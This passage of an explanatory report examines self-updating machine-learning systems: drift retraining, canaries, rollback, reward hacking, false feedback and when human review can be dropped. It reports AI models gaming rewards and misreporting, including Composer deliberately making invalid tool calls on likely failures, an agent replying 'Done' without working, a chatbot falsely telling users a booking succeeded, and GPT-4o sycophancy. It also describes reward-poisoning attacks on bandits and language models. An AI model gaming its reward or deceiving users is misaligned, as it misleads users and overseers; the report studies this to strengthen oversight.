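The news site gets 6,390 visits in about nine minutes, but it couldn't use these settings because, at a click rate of 5%, 600 visits produce about 30 clicks, far too few to compare two policies. If a reward takes 60 days to arrive, the three waits alone would last 180 days.

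### The test on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on eight public data streams and five more that they made by adding drift or corruption to public data. They compared it with six alternatives:

- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining whenever the detector finds drift, and using the new model immediately
- sending alerts only
- retraining whenever the detector finds drift, with RAR's canary but none of its other conditions
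- retraining after detection only if the expected gain exceeds the cost

The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20% of it. The team ran each method that uses a canary 30 times, with a different random seed each time. The seed changed only which cases went to the new model in the first canary stage.

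They had predicted that RAR would beat the simpler policies in most combinations of stream and cost, but it didn't. The next table gives the scores on five streams when retraining costs as much as one wrong prediction. The last column comes from a later experiment that had neither the canary nor rollback, because RAR rolls back only during a canary.

| Stream | Never respond | Retrain every 2,700 cases | Retrain after detection | RAR | RAR without canary |
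|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 32,430 | 33,157 | 32,538 | 32,623 | 34,241 |
| Insects, abrupt changes | 171,634 | 194,122 | 187,024 | 189,793 | 201,647 |
| Forest cover | 237,095 | 391,981 | 401,208 | 372,416 | 386,658 |
| Flights, corrupted data | 291,319 | 313,040 | 314,664 | 291,868 | 306,744 |
| Poker hands, no drift | 513,697 | 513,318 | 513,697 | 513,697 | 513,697 |

At this low cost, RAR with its canary did not beat the best of its six alternatives on any stream. One of the two simple retraining policies had the best or joint-best average score of the six on 11 of the 13 streams. On the other two, both based on forest cover, the policy that weighs the expected gain against the cost did better. Removing the canary raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the poker hands. The canary had rejected many models that would have been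 improvements, and it delayed the others. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 61 times with the canary and 99 times without it.

Without the canary, RAR had a higher average score than all six alternatives on four streams. This suggests that its retraining conditions were often useful and that the canary caused much of the loss.

The ranking changes when retraining is expensive. On four streams, within a range of costs, RAR beat never responding, retraining on a schedule and retraining after detection.

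| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity with corruption, then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Below these ranges, retraining more often is better, and above them, doing nothing is better. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the answer depended on the random seed. The four streams with such a range come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results.

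The comparison also leaves out the policy that weighs the gain from retraining against its cost. When one retraining was counted as equal to 100 wrong predictions, RAR did better than that policy on five streams and worse on the other eight.

RAR did make fewer apparently needless updates. In the electricity stream with abrupt drift, it retrained twice before the added drift began, while the method that retrains after detection did so 17 times. Some of those 17 updates may have been justified, because the original data also drift.

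*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) also found that a simple schedule is hard to beat. The study limited how often each method could retrain and kept the old model in service until its replacement was ready. After a lasting change in artificial data, scheduled retraining was about 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than retraining in response to alarms. An alarm based on the error rate used most of its allowed retrainings on noise before any drift occurred, while a statistical drift detector missed gradual changes. Alarms worked better when conditions kept switching back and forth. If the model also learned a little from every new case, the choice of retraining method hardly mattered.

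### Rare disasters and policies that shape their own data

The strongest argument for a canary is that it limits the damage from a very bad update. Without a canary, a completely broken model would handle all 2,300 cases, but in RAR's first canary stage it handles at most about 460, and earlier checks may remove it sooner.

The test provides little evidence of how much this protection is worth. It counts all wrong predictions equally, whether minor or dangerous. It would also hardly ever include rare faults. If one update in 1,000 were disastrous, a run with 61 updates would have about a 6% chance of including one. Repeating the run with 30 seeds doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same data.

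On the forest data, the canary reduced the score by 14,242. An owner might accept that loss to prevent a single update that would do more harm, but would need separate evidence of how likely such an update is and how often the canary would catch it. Adding the canary to retraining after detection reduced the largest temporary fall in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams.

One stream tested rollback against subtle data corruption, in which some measurements changed units and some values went missing. The corruption was meant to get past the data check so that the canary would have to catch the damage, and the check flagged only 0.5% of the corrupted cases. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back a poor model after the corruption began. Its average score was still lower than that of retraining after detection (301,518 versus 327,337). RAR trained on fewer answers, which particularly hurt the learning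 algorithm used in the test.

Retraining after detection also beat RAR on the stream with obvious corruption ("Flights, corrupted data" in the table). But all of its retraining happened before the corruption began, so this result doesn't show that training on corrupted data is harmless.

The test also covers only predictions, where the right answer was the same whichever model was in service. A headline policy affects its own data, so running the old model only in shadow, as RAR does in its second canary stage, isn't enough to judge a headline policy. The news site would have to keep a random share of visits on the old policy or estimate the old policy's performance from the log. The test also didn't include readers whose habits change in response to what they see.

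### Rolling back to an outdated version

Suppose the news site's policies age as fast as MSN's, which fell to 73% of a fresh policy's click rate after one day and 46% after two. Suppose also that a faulty update has reduced the site's click rate from 5% to 4%.

| Option | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Keep the faulty policy | 4.0% |
| Roll back to yesterday's version | 3.7% |
| Roll back to the version from two days ago | 2.3% |
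| Fall back to the editors' first choice | 4.5% |

Either rollback would make things worse, even though the diagnosis was correct. The best response is to show the editors' first choice while the site trains a new policy on clean data. Before any rollback, the site should use the log to estimate how the older version would perform now.

RAR avoids most of this problem by rolling back only during a canary, when the previous model has just been in service. But if a fault first appears after promotion, RAR can't return to the earlier model and has to train another. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that in fields such as credit and health care, an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining.

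*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses a fallback first. The controller requests the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate. If the limit is above 20%, it passes selected cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a rollback or retraining. It also enforces a minimum time between rollbacks and between retrainings.

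On a stream of medical images from several hospitals, the full controller had no safety violations, compared with seven for a version without the upper limit and nine for scheduled retraining. It also recovered from drift in 62 steps, while the other two took almost 100. A controller that hands over cases whenever it can't show that the error rate is low will have few violations almost by design, but somebody has to handle those cases, and a hospital may not have enough doctors available. The news site can always fall back on the editors' ranking.

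### Restoring the policy but not the data

A rollback restores the policy but does not change the training records. Suppose the location fault lasts six hours and the site trains each new policy on the previous 24 hours of records. The fault affects about 250,000 of the million training records. If the site rolls back and then retrains as usual, it will train the new policy on the bad records. Some of them stay in the training window until 24 hours after the repair.

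The site therefore needs to mark the affected records and exclude them from training. It should also reset anything else that learned from them, such as running averages and drift detectors. RAR resets its drift detector after a rollback and filters out obviously corrupted cases so that continuing corruption doesn't set off the detector again. But on one insect stream, removing this filter raised RAR's score by 13,030, probably because the filter had delayed the detection of real changes.

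The site can still use records made while a bad policy was in service, as long as their contexts and propensities are correct. If a faulty update showed everyone sport, for example, the clicks are still genuine responses to sport. Deleting everything from that period would discard those responses, along with any evidence of real drift.

### Going back and forth between retraining and rollback

Suppose corrupted data reduce the accuracy of the current model. The system retrains on those data, the new model fails its canary, and the system rolls back. The old model is still inaccurate, so the detector goes off and the system retrains again. This can continue until someone repairs the data. Under RAR's assumptions, each round costs as much as 1.2 retrainings, not counting the errors made during the canary.

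A hold breaks the cycle, but one that lasts too long can block a useful update. Sadeghian and colleagues compared RAR's two kinds of hold with a single fixed hold of 5,000 cases. In the stream they had planned for this test, neither version was still on hold when the real drift began, and they scored almost the same.

They then designed another stream with 2,266 corrupted cases, then 500 clean cases, then a real change. RAR's hard hold ended 146 cases before the change, while the fixed hold was still in force. RAR was 67.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for the fixed hold. If the change had come 200 cases earlier, both versions would have been on hold. Ending a hold when the data are clean can therefore help, but this result doesn't show how often the timing will be right.

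### A controller for a reactor test facility

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) applies similar rules to an experimental facility that contains the main cooling components of a nuclear reactor. Every second, a model forecasts temperatures, pressures and flow rates for the next ten seconds. The controller can leave the model alone, raise an alarm, adjust the model slightly or train new candidates in the background.

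The controller starts training candidates after two consecutive periods of critical error, or after eight periods of high error if there is other evidence of drift. It then waits at least six periods before intervening again. A candidate can replace the current model only if it reduces the average error without worsening the largest errors, the share of errors above the warning level, or the share of physically implausible forecasts. RAR's promotion test compares only how often each model is right, so RAR could promote a model that makes fewer but more serious mistakes.

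Language-model agents diagnose errors, suggest which candidates to train and can object to a promotion, but fixed rules determine the final decision. Lim and colleagues tested the controller on recordings of two operating conditions missing from the original training data.

| Method | Average error | Forecasts above the warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Train candidates on a schedule | 6.96 | 54.1% |
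| Fixed rules without agents | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Scheduled training, with five agents reviewing every step | 5.72 | 35.8% |

Two recordings with three random seeds each gave only six comparisons. They support the claim that the full controller is better than the original model, but they can't establish which adaptive method is best. The final models also had a lower average error on the original training data, 1.96 compared with 2.91, so adapting to the new conditions hadn't made them worse on the old ones.

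The controller rolls back if a forecast isn't a valid number or if more than 2% of forecast values fall outside plausible limits. It can also roll back after persistent large errors, but the team switched that rule off for the test. A model that gave plausible but badly wrong forecasts could therefore stay in service until a better candidate replaced it.

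## When the reward itself misleads: reward hacking and manipulated feedback

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A headline policy can do this because the news site wants readers to find something worth reading but measures clicks, which a policy can increase without helping readers. The reactor controller can check each forecast against the temperatures that follow, but the headline policy has no such check.

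None of the safeguards described so far will catch reward hacking if they use the same reward as the training program. Suppose an update favours headlines that exaggerate what is in the article, and the click rate rises from 5.0% to 5.3%. The challenger passes its live test, its lead over the holdout grows, the cumulative sum test stays near zero, and nothing triggers a rollback. A stricter test or more traffic wouldn't help, because the rise in clicks is real.

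*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of very simple hacks by software agents that do office work. An agent may create an empty spreadsheet if the test only checks that a file exists, and some agents reply "Done" without doing the task.

### Cursor's two self-updating models

Cursor, a programming tool, has published unusually detailed accounts of reward hacking in a live service. (It was renamed Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Cursor trains Tab, its model for suggesting edits, by making suggestions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. This method needs data from the current version, so Cursor must release each version before collecting data for the next, which is why Tab's updates are only hours apart.

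*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

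Composer, a larger model, carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model to increase the reward.
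4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. It releases the new version if the tests show no significant loss.

In A/B tests of the method, the measure of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the size of the tests or the margins of error, or say whether a person approves each release.

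### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a set format, known as tool calls. Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call has no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

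The Oralytics trial also excluded malformed records from retraining, which was reasonable because the policy could not cause the faults in the app data. Such a filter becomes a loophole when the policy can produce bad records itself.

The second hack was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are often useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask them never reversed, no matter how rarely Composer edited anything.

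An invented example shows how this can look like an improvement. Of 100 requests, 60 are easy, and users keep 90% of the edits. The other 40 are risky, and users keep half of the edits.

| Measure | Composer always edits | Composer asks a question on risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 60 |
| Edits kept | 74 | 54 |
| Share of edits kept | 74% | 90% |

A promotion rule based on the share of edits kept would select the second version, even though users get 20 fewer useful edits (ignoring any that follow their answers). Counting kept edits per request would select the first version instead. Jackson and colleagues don't say which measure they used to calculate the 2.28% gain.

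Cursor found the problem because it also monitored how often Composer made edits, and that rate was falling sharply. It then changed the reward to stabilise the rate. A rollback would have helped only briefly, because further training on the same reward would have produced the same behaviour.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends rewarding questions when a request is unclear and penalising excessive ones. This requires judging whether a request is unclear without relying on whether the model asked a question. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate set of tests for how the model handles ambiguous requests, which could provide part of that judgement.

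### Do real users make hacking harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Live training removes one source of error. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then use tricks that earn more reward there. But if a model behaves differently in simulations, the tests before each release are also less reliable.

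Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor found such hacks with automated monitoring tools. In both simulated and live training, the company caught hacks by monitoring the model's behaviour as well as its score.

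Users can expose a hack only if they notice it. A single clarifying question looks reasonable, so the problem was visible only in the rate of such questions over many sessions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because they gave worse ratings when it mentioned the error.

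Users' objections also have to reach the training data. Cursor discarded the whole example when a tool call was broken, so no objection from a user could have lowered the reward.

Users may even give positive feedback to replies that exploit the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in Meta's chatbot, where users can add a heart to a reply. They trained a model to predict hearts and made its predictions part of the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, and each version answered at least a million prompts. A separate model trained on experts' judgements produced the helpfulness scores.

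| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The third version learned to say goodbye unnecessarily, sometimes in every reply. Its users still gave more hearts overall, so a promotion rule based on hearts would have selected the least helpful version.

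Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the prediction model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts, but Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictions to screen releases only alongside separate checks, such as those for helpfulness and safety.

Harm can also be concentrated among a few users. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, users simulated by language models discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and only 2% of them rated harmful encouragement favourably. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from information about them and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no increase in either. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such targeting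 can occur but not how common it is.

This kind of harm would barely show up in an average. If a policy at the news site halved satisfaction for 2% of readers, the overall average would fall by only 1%.

Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Behdin and colleagues make a similar assumption. They recommend continual learning only when the feedback can be trusted, and they count clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable. Cursor's experience suggests that real users can provide evidence of a hack, but someone still has to look for it and correct the reward.

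### GPT-4o: an update that people reviewed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too agreeable. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Unlike in an unattended system, people had tested the update and approved its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why their review didn't prevent the problem.

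The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings in its A/B tests before releases, along with users' preferences between two answers and usage data. Training and testing therefore shared a measure. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, and the offline tests generally looked good, but no release test specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with users too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively.

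An automatic promotion rule based on the same measures would probably have led to the same decision. The human testers had noticed something that the measures did not detect, but OpenAI gave more weight to the measures.

People were more useful after the release. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A rule that monitored only thumbs ratings might never have triggered a rollback.

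OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. An unattended system could adopt the new tests, but it has no equivalent of a tester who feels that something is off.

### False feedback from outsiders

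In the cases so far, users responded honestly, even if their responses were a poor guide. Outsiders may also supply false feedback on purpose, as when a publisher pays people to click on its stories.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker who can change rewards before they reach the algorithm can make two common bandit algorithms choose a poor action almost every time. The total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so going from a million decisions to a billion increases it by roughly half. The total stays small because the attacker only has to reduce the rewards of the other actions, which the algorithm chooses less and less often.

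This result assumes that exploration fades over time. The news site always explores on 10% of visits, so an attacker would have to keep interfering. Suppose politics gets clicks on 5% of visits and every other topic on 4%, but the policy has come to favour arts. Politics now appears on only 25,000 visits a day and gets 1,250 clicks. Hiding just over 250 of them would make politics look worse than arts, and the site would lose about 9,000 clicks a day compared with favouring politics.

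Manipulation takes more effort for an outsider who can only add false clicks. While the policy still rarely shows arts, about 250 false clicks a day could make arts look better than politics. Once the policy favours arts, it shows the topic on 925,000 visits a day, and the outsider needs about 9,250 false clicks a day to keep arts ahead. The site should therefore check for manipulation if a topic's click rate drops as soon as the topic gets more traffic.

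*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the theory to any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed action. An attacker can steer almost all of such an algorithm's decisions while the average change to the reward per decision shrinks towards zero, so the no-regret guarantee doesn't protect against false rewards.

Similar attacks can work on language models trained on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a simulated attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers. A few hundred such interactions were enough to make a model repeat false claims to other users or write insecure code, with little effect on its score on a standard test of general knowledge.

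The experiments used small models. In one set, the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a much larger share than one person would supply to a popular service. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If that also applies to ratings, a large service can't rely on honest users' ratings to outweigh an attacker's.

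### Gradual changes to an adaptive baseline

A moving baseline that hides a slow decline in clicks can also let a slow build-up of false feedback past a filter. Suppose the news site ignores a day's "not interested" votes when their number is more than 10% above the average of the previous 28 days. If outsiders add enough false votes to raise the daily total by 0.5% each day, each total is only about 7% above that average, so the filter accepts it. After 100 days, the daily total is 65% higher than at the start.

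A fixed baseline would have triggered the filter on day 20. The filter would also trigger if the site gained many honest readers, so the site should compare votes per visit and have someone investigate before updating the baseline.

Cursor regularly replaces its test set, CursorBench, with harder versions, and the typical task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first. New tasks keep the test relevant, but comparing scores from different versions can't show whether the model has slowly lost an ability. Running an older version alongside the new one would provide a fixed reference.

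### Measures that training doesn't use

An independent measure helps only if the policy can't raise it in the same way as the reward. At the news site, clicks and visits to article pages are separate numbers, but a misleading headline increases both. The share of readers who finish the article would be more informative.

Adding a measure to the reward makes it less useful as an independent check. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to correct such behaviour. That can fix a known problem, but the model may learn to exploit the new reward too, so some measures should stay out of training.

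These measures also need to be able to block a release. In *AgentX*, guardrails can block a change even when its A/B result is good, and the system uses the failure to guide later changes. This is stricter than combining every measure into one weighted score, where a large enough gain in clicks can offset any loss elsewhere. Han and colleagues suggest a similar rule for training, counting hearts only if the reply was also helpful enough, but they haven't tested it.

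### Limiting influence and delaying learning

The news site can limit how much any one reader affects training. If it counts at most five clicks per account each day, an outsider needs 50 accounts to supply 250 false clicks in a day and 1,850 to supply 9,250. Someone who can create accounts easily could still do this, so the site might also ignore clicks from accounts less than a few months old. But training would then reflect new readers' tastes less well, and the daily limit also reduces the influence of the most active readers.

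Learning algorithms can also limit the effect of suspicious records. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tested five algorithms on three datasets while an attacker corrupted the information they received about each case. The two designed to resist corruption lost less reward than the others, but their performance varied between datasets because resisting bad data can slow learning from good data.

Many such defences exist, but *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that most existing studies assume each action has a fixed distribution of rewards. Readers' tastes change, so the news site would also need a method that doesn't mistake those changes for an attack.

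Another defence is to wait before training on new feedback, which gives the site time to find and remove false clicks. How long it can wait depends on how quickly its policies become outdated. At MSN, a two-day delay would probably do more damage than most attacks, while a lender could wait for weeks.

Waiting is also difficult for Cursor, because its training method works best with data from the current version. Jackson and colleagues warn that using older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A service that needs frequent updates could instead train a policy that is updated less often on checked data, and let the frequently updated policy differ from it only slightly. False feedback could still affect the frequently updated policy, but only within that limit until the service had time to remove it.

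## When human review can be left out, and what the rules require

At Cursor and OpenAI, people found the faults in the reward and corrected them. An owner who lets a policy update itself without approval therefore needs a reason to think that a reviewer would add little. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The world changes faster than people can review updates.
2. A usable reward keeps arriving after release.
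3. Each error is small and can be undone.
4. Automatic checks catch what a reviewer would catch.

Rapid change and a steady reward are reasons to update a policy often, but the case for doing so without human review depends instead on the claims about errors and automatic checks.

### Does the world change faster than people can review?

Behdin and colleagues make the fullest case for policies that never stop learning. They argue that most policies in service always have more to learn, because the world is more complex than any policy can represent. A program that has solved checkers can stop learning because its play can't improve, but even a robot arm that repeats one task for years will lose accuracy as its joints wear. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a policy that kept learning still worked.

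Behdin and colleagues object mainly to people deciding when and how a policy should be retrained. One can accept this objection and still want a reviewer, because a system could make both decisions itself and have a person check the result. The drawback of requiring approval would then be the delay.

Suppose a review takes two hours. If the news site's policies age like MSN's, they lose 27% of their clicks in the first day. If that loss builds up evenly, delaying every policy by two hours loses about 2.3% of clicks, which is 1,100 a day or about 34,000 a month. An update that halved the click rate for a whole day would lose 25,000, so the reviewer would have to prevent more than one such day a month to make up for the delay.

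By contrast, if a lender's policy loses 1% of its value over a month, it loses only about 0.003% during a two-hour review and less than 0.1% during a two-day review.

### Does a usable reward keep arriving?

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call measurable deployment, in which a policy can't be perfect but still receives a reward after release. They suggest owners ask whether the system gets continuing feedback, whether it deteriorates if left alone, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers are yes, keeping the policy fixed loses performance.

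They also describe where the condition fails. A robot vacuum cleaner can be scored on everything it does in a test facility, but it gets only sporadic feedback in a home. A worn sensor may send misleading readings, and the policy will learn from them. Without any rewards, a learner has nothing to learn from, but if rewards are only delayed, it can sometimes learn from changes in its own estimate of how well things are going.

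The harder problem is a reward that arrives promptly for every decision but measures the wrong thing, as hearts did in Meta's chatbot. The three questions for owners cover neither this problem nor whether a bad update can be undone.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that fixed policies are safer by arguing that a fixed policy either deteriorates or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. That is a good argument against never updating a policy, but it doesn't rule out having a person check the updates. The precautions they recommend include fallback policies, continuous monitoring of safety limits, and tests before release in which developers deliberately disturb the rewards and inputs. They also suggest that a learner could adapt to new safety laws without being rebuilt, though somebody would still have to turn each law into a reward or a limit.

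### Lyft's driver matching

One of their main examples, the ride service Lyft, satisfies both conditions unusually well. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft replaced its method of assigning drivers to riders with one that learns continuously. The work began in early 2020, when the pandemic had upset the balance between drivers and riders everywhere.

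Every few seconds, Lyft's software collects the waiting riders and available drivers, scores each possible match, and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. In the new system, the scores depend on how much a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before stopping and another earns $150, the estimate for Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

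Now suppose a driver there could take a $45 trip to San Francisco, where the estimate on arrival is $200 (an invented figure). Ignoring cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the trip is worth $245. That is $20 more than the driver could otherwise expect, so the match gets a score of 20. If the match goes ahead, the system also corrects its estimate for Oakland:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (fare + estimate at destination − old estimate).

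With a learning rate of 1%, the estimate rises from $225 to $225.20. Conditions change quickly enough to need corrections every few seconds, and nobody could approve them at that rate. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and fell back by the end of the week.

The learner controls only these estimates. People designed the matching procedure and decided what counts as a reward. Azagirre and colleagues avoided deep learning for the estimates because they considered it too opaque for such a critical part of the service. An engineer can plot Lyft's estimates on a map of San Francisco and see whether they make sense.

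### How Lyft tested it

Lyft couldn't use an ordinary A/B test, because a method that spread drivers more evenly for half the riders would also have helped the other half. The company instead ran switchback experiments, which alternate a whole market between two methods and compare the periods.

Azagirre and colleagues explain the design using one-hour periods as an example. In each pair of hours, one method, chosen at random, runs first and the other runs second. The order is reversed the following week, so each method runs on Monday at both midnight and 1 am over the two weeks. Each region has its own random schedule. The analysis leaves out data from just before and just after each switch, when the effects of the two methods overlap.

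Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so the real periods had to be longer than four hours. A region has 168 one-hour periods a week but at most 42 four-hour periods, which is one reason the experiment ran for a month.

| Measure | Change with the new method |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
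| Revenue | Over $30 million more a year |

The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models. The measures agree, which is reassuring because a policy that merely exploited its reward would be less likely to also improve riders' ratings. Lyft deployed the method everywhere in late 2021.

The experiment didn't test individual updates, and its periods were too short to reveal slow changes in drivers' or riders' habits. People also did a lot of reviewing before the release. An early version didn't account for some complications of the market and recommended a significant number of poor matches.

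Azagirre and colleagues observe that self-updating systems are still rare in critical operations because "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult for many people". Their results are a good reason to trust Lyft's algorithm. Lyft earned that trust by testing the learning method for a month in every region, and owners of other systems can't assume the same result for a method they haven't tested.

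### Are errors small and reversible?

Reviewing every update would prevent little harm when mistakes are minor and can be corrected quickly. A poor headline loses the news site at most one click, and the site can replace a policy within hours. A poor match at Lyft makes someone wait a few more minutes, and Lyft can correct its estimates within seconds.

However, a policy repeats its errors, so the total harm depends on the harm per decision and on how many decisions the policy makes before something stops it. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a day, and a faulty update raises the share that default from 3% to 5%. That is 20 extra defaults a day. If the lender waited the usual 12 months to label the first loans good or bad, by then it would have made about 7,300 loans that would default because of the fault. Missed payments would give an earlier warning, but a rollback can't cancel loans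 already made or repair the borrowers' credit records.

Some errors are permanent, even in services that look harmless. Behdin and colleagues warn researchers against judging a continual learner only by its long-run average reward, because that measure assumes the system can recover from anything. But machines break, and users leave for good. They also mention disasters so rare that a learner may treat them as impossible.

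Limits on the policy's actions are the best answer to this objection. Suppose a faulty pricing policy offers a $100 hotel room for $10 and gets 50 bookings an hour. The hotel loses $4,500 an hour. If a fixed rule keeps every price within 20% of $100, the hotel can lose at most $1,000 on those 50 bookings.

### Do automatic checks catch what reviewers would?

Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, tested a system that does much of the work between reviews. Language-model agents at Trip.com, a travel company, proposed changes to the model that ranks accommodation in search results, wrote the code, trained the new versions and analysed the results. Three different language models voted on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change, and a scientist decided when they disagreed.

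The agents judged each version by the average of six AUC values, calculated on seven days of data the model hadn't seen. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a booking, above a randomly chosen negative one. Wu and Hsieh say the loop could run without a person approving each step because of this shared measure.

| | People's redesign | Agents' further changes |
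|---|---|---|
| Rise in average AUC | 0.00118 | 0.00083 |
| Time | About a month | About a week |
| Computing time on graphics processors | About 150 hours | About 1,650 hours |

The comparison is uneven because the agents inherited infrastructure built during the first month. Each result also comes from a single training run. One of the changes the agents kept raised the average by only 0.00002, which Wu and Hsieh say could be due to chance.

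The agents sometimes wrote faulty code that improved the score. For example, a version could score higher because a mistake had made the model larger. Without code review, the system could have selected that version and credited the improvement to the intended change. People checked the code using the readable notes that the agents kept on each version. An automatic limit on model size would catch the same mistake next time, but someone first had to discover that it could happen.

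Trip.com didn't let the agents release anything. The final version went through the company's standard process, which tests many changes together in a live A/B test, so Wu and Hsieh make no claim about how much the agents' changes improved the live service. The study supports leaving people out of individual experiments when a clear measure exists, but it provides no evidence for leaving them out of releases.

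A human reviewer would miss some faults too, and noticing a problem doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and the company released it anyway. Automatic checks are more consistent than people at comparing versions and finding known faults, but people are more likely to notice faults nobody thought to check for, at least when they have time to look.

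### Headlines, prices, credit and treatment

The four premises lead to different answers for different decisions.

| Decision | Does change outrun review? | Is the reward usable? | Are errors small and reversible? | Would automatic checks be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of news | Often | Clicks come at once but can mislead | Usually | For technical faults and falling clicks |
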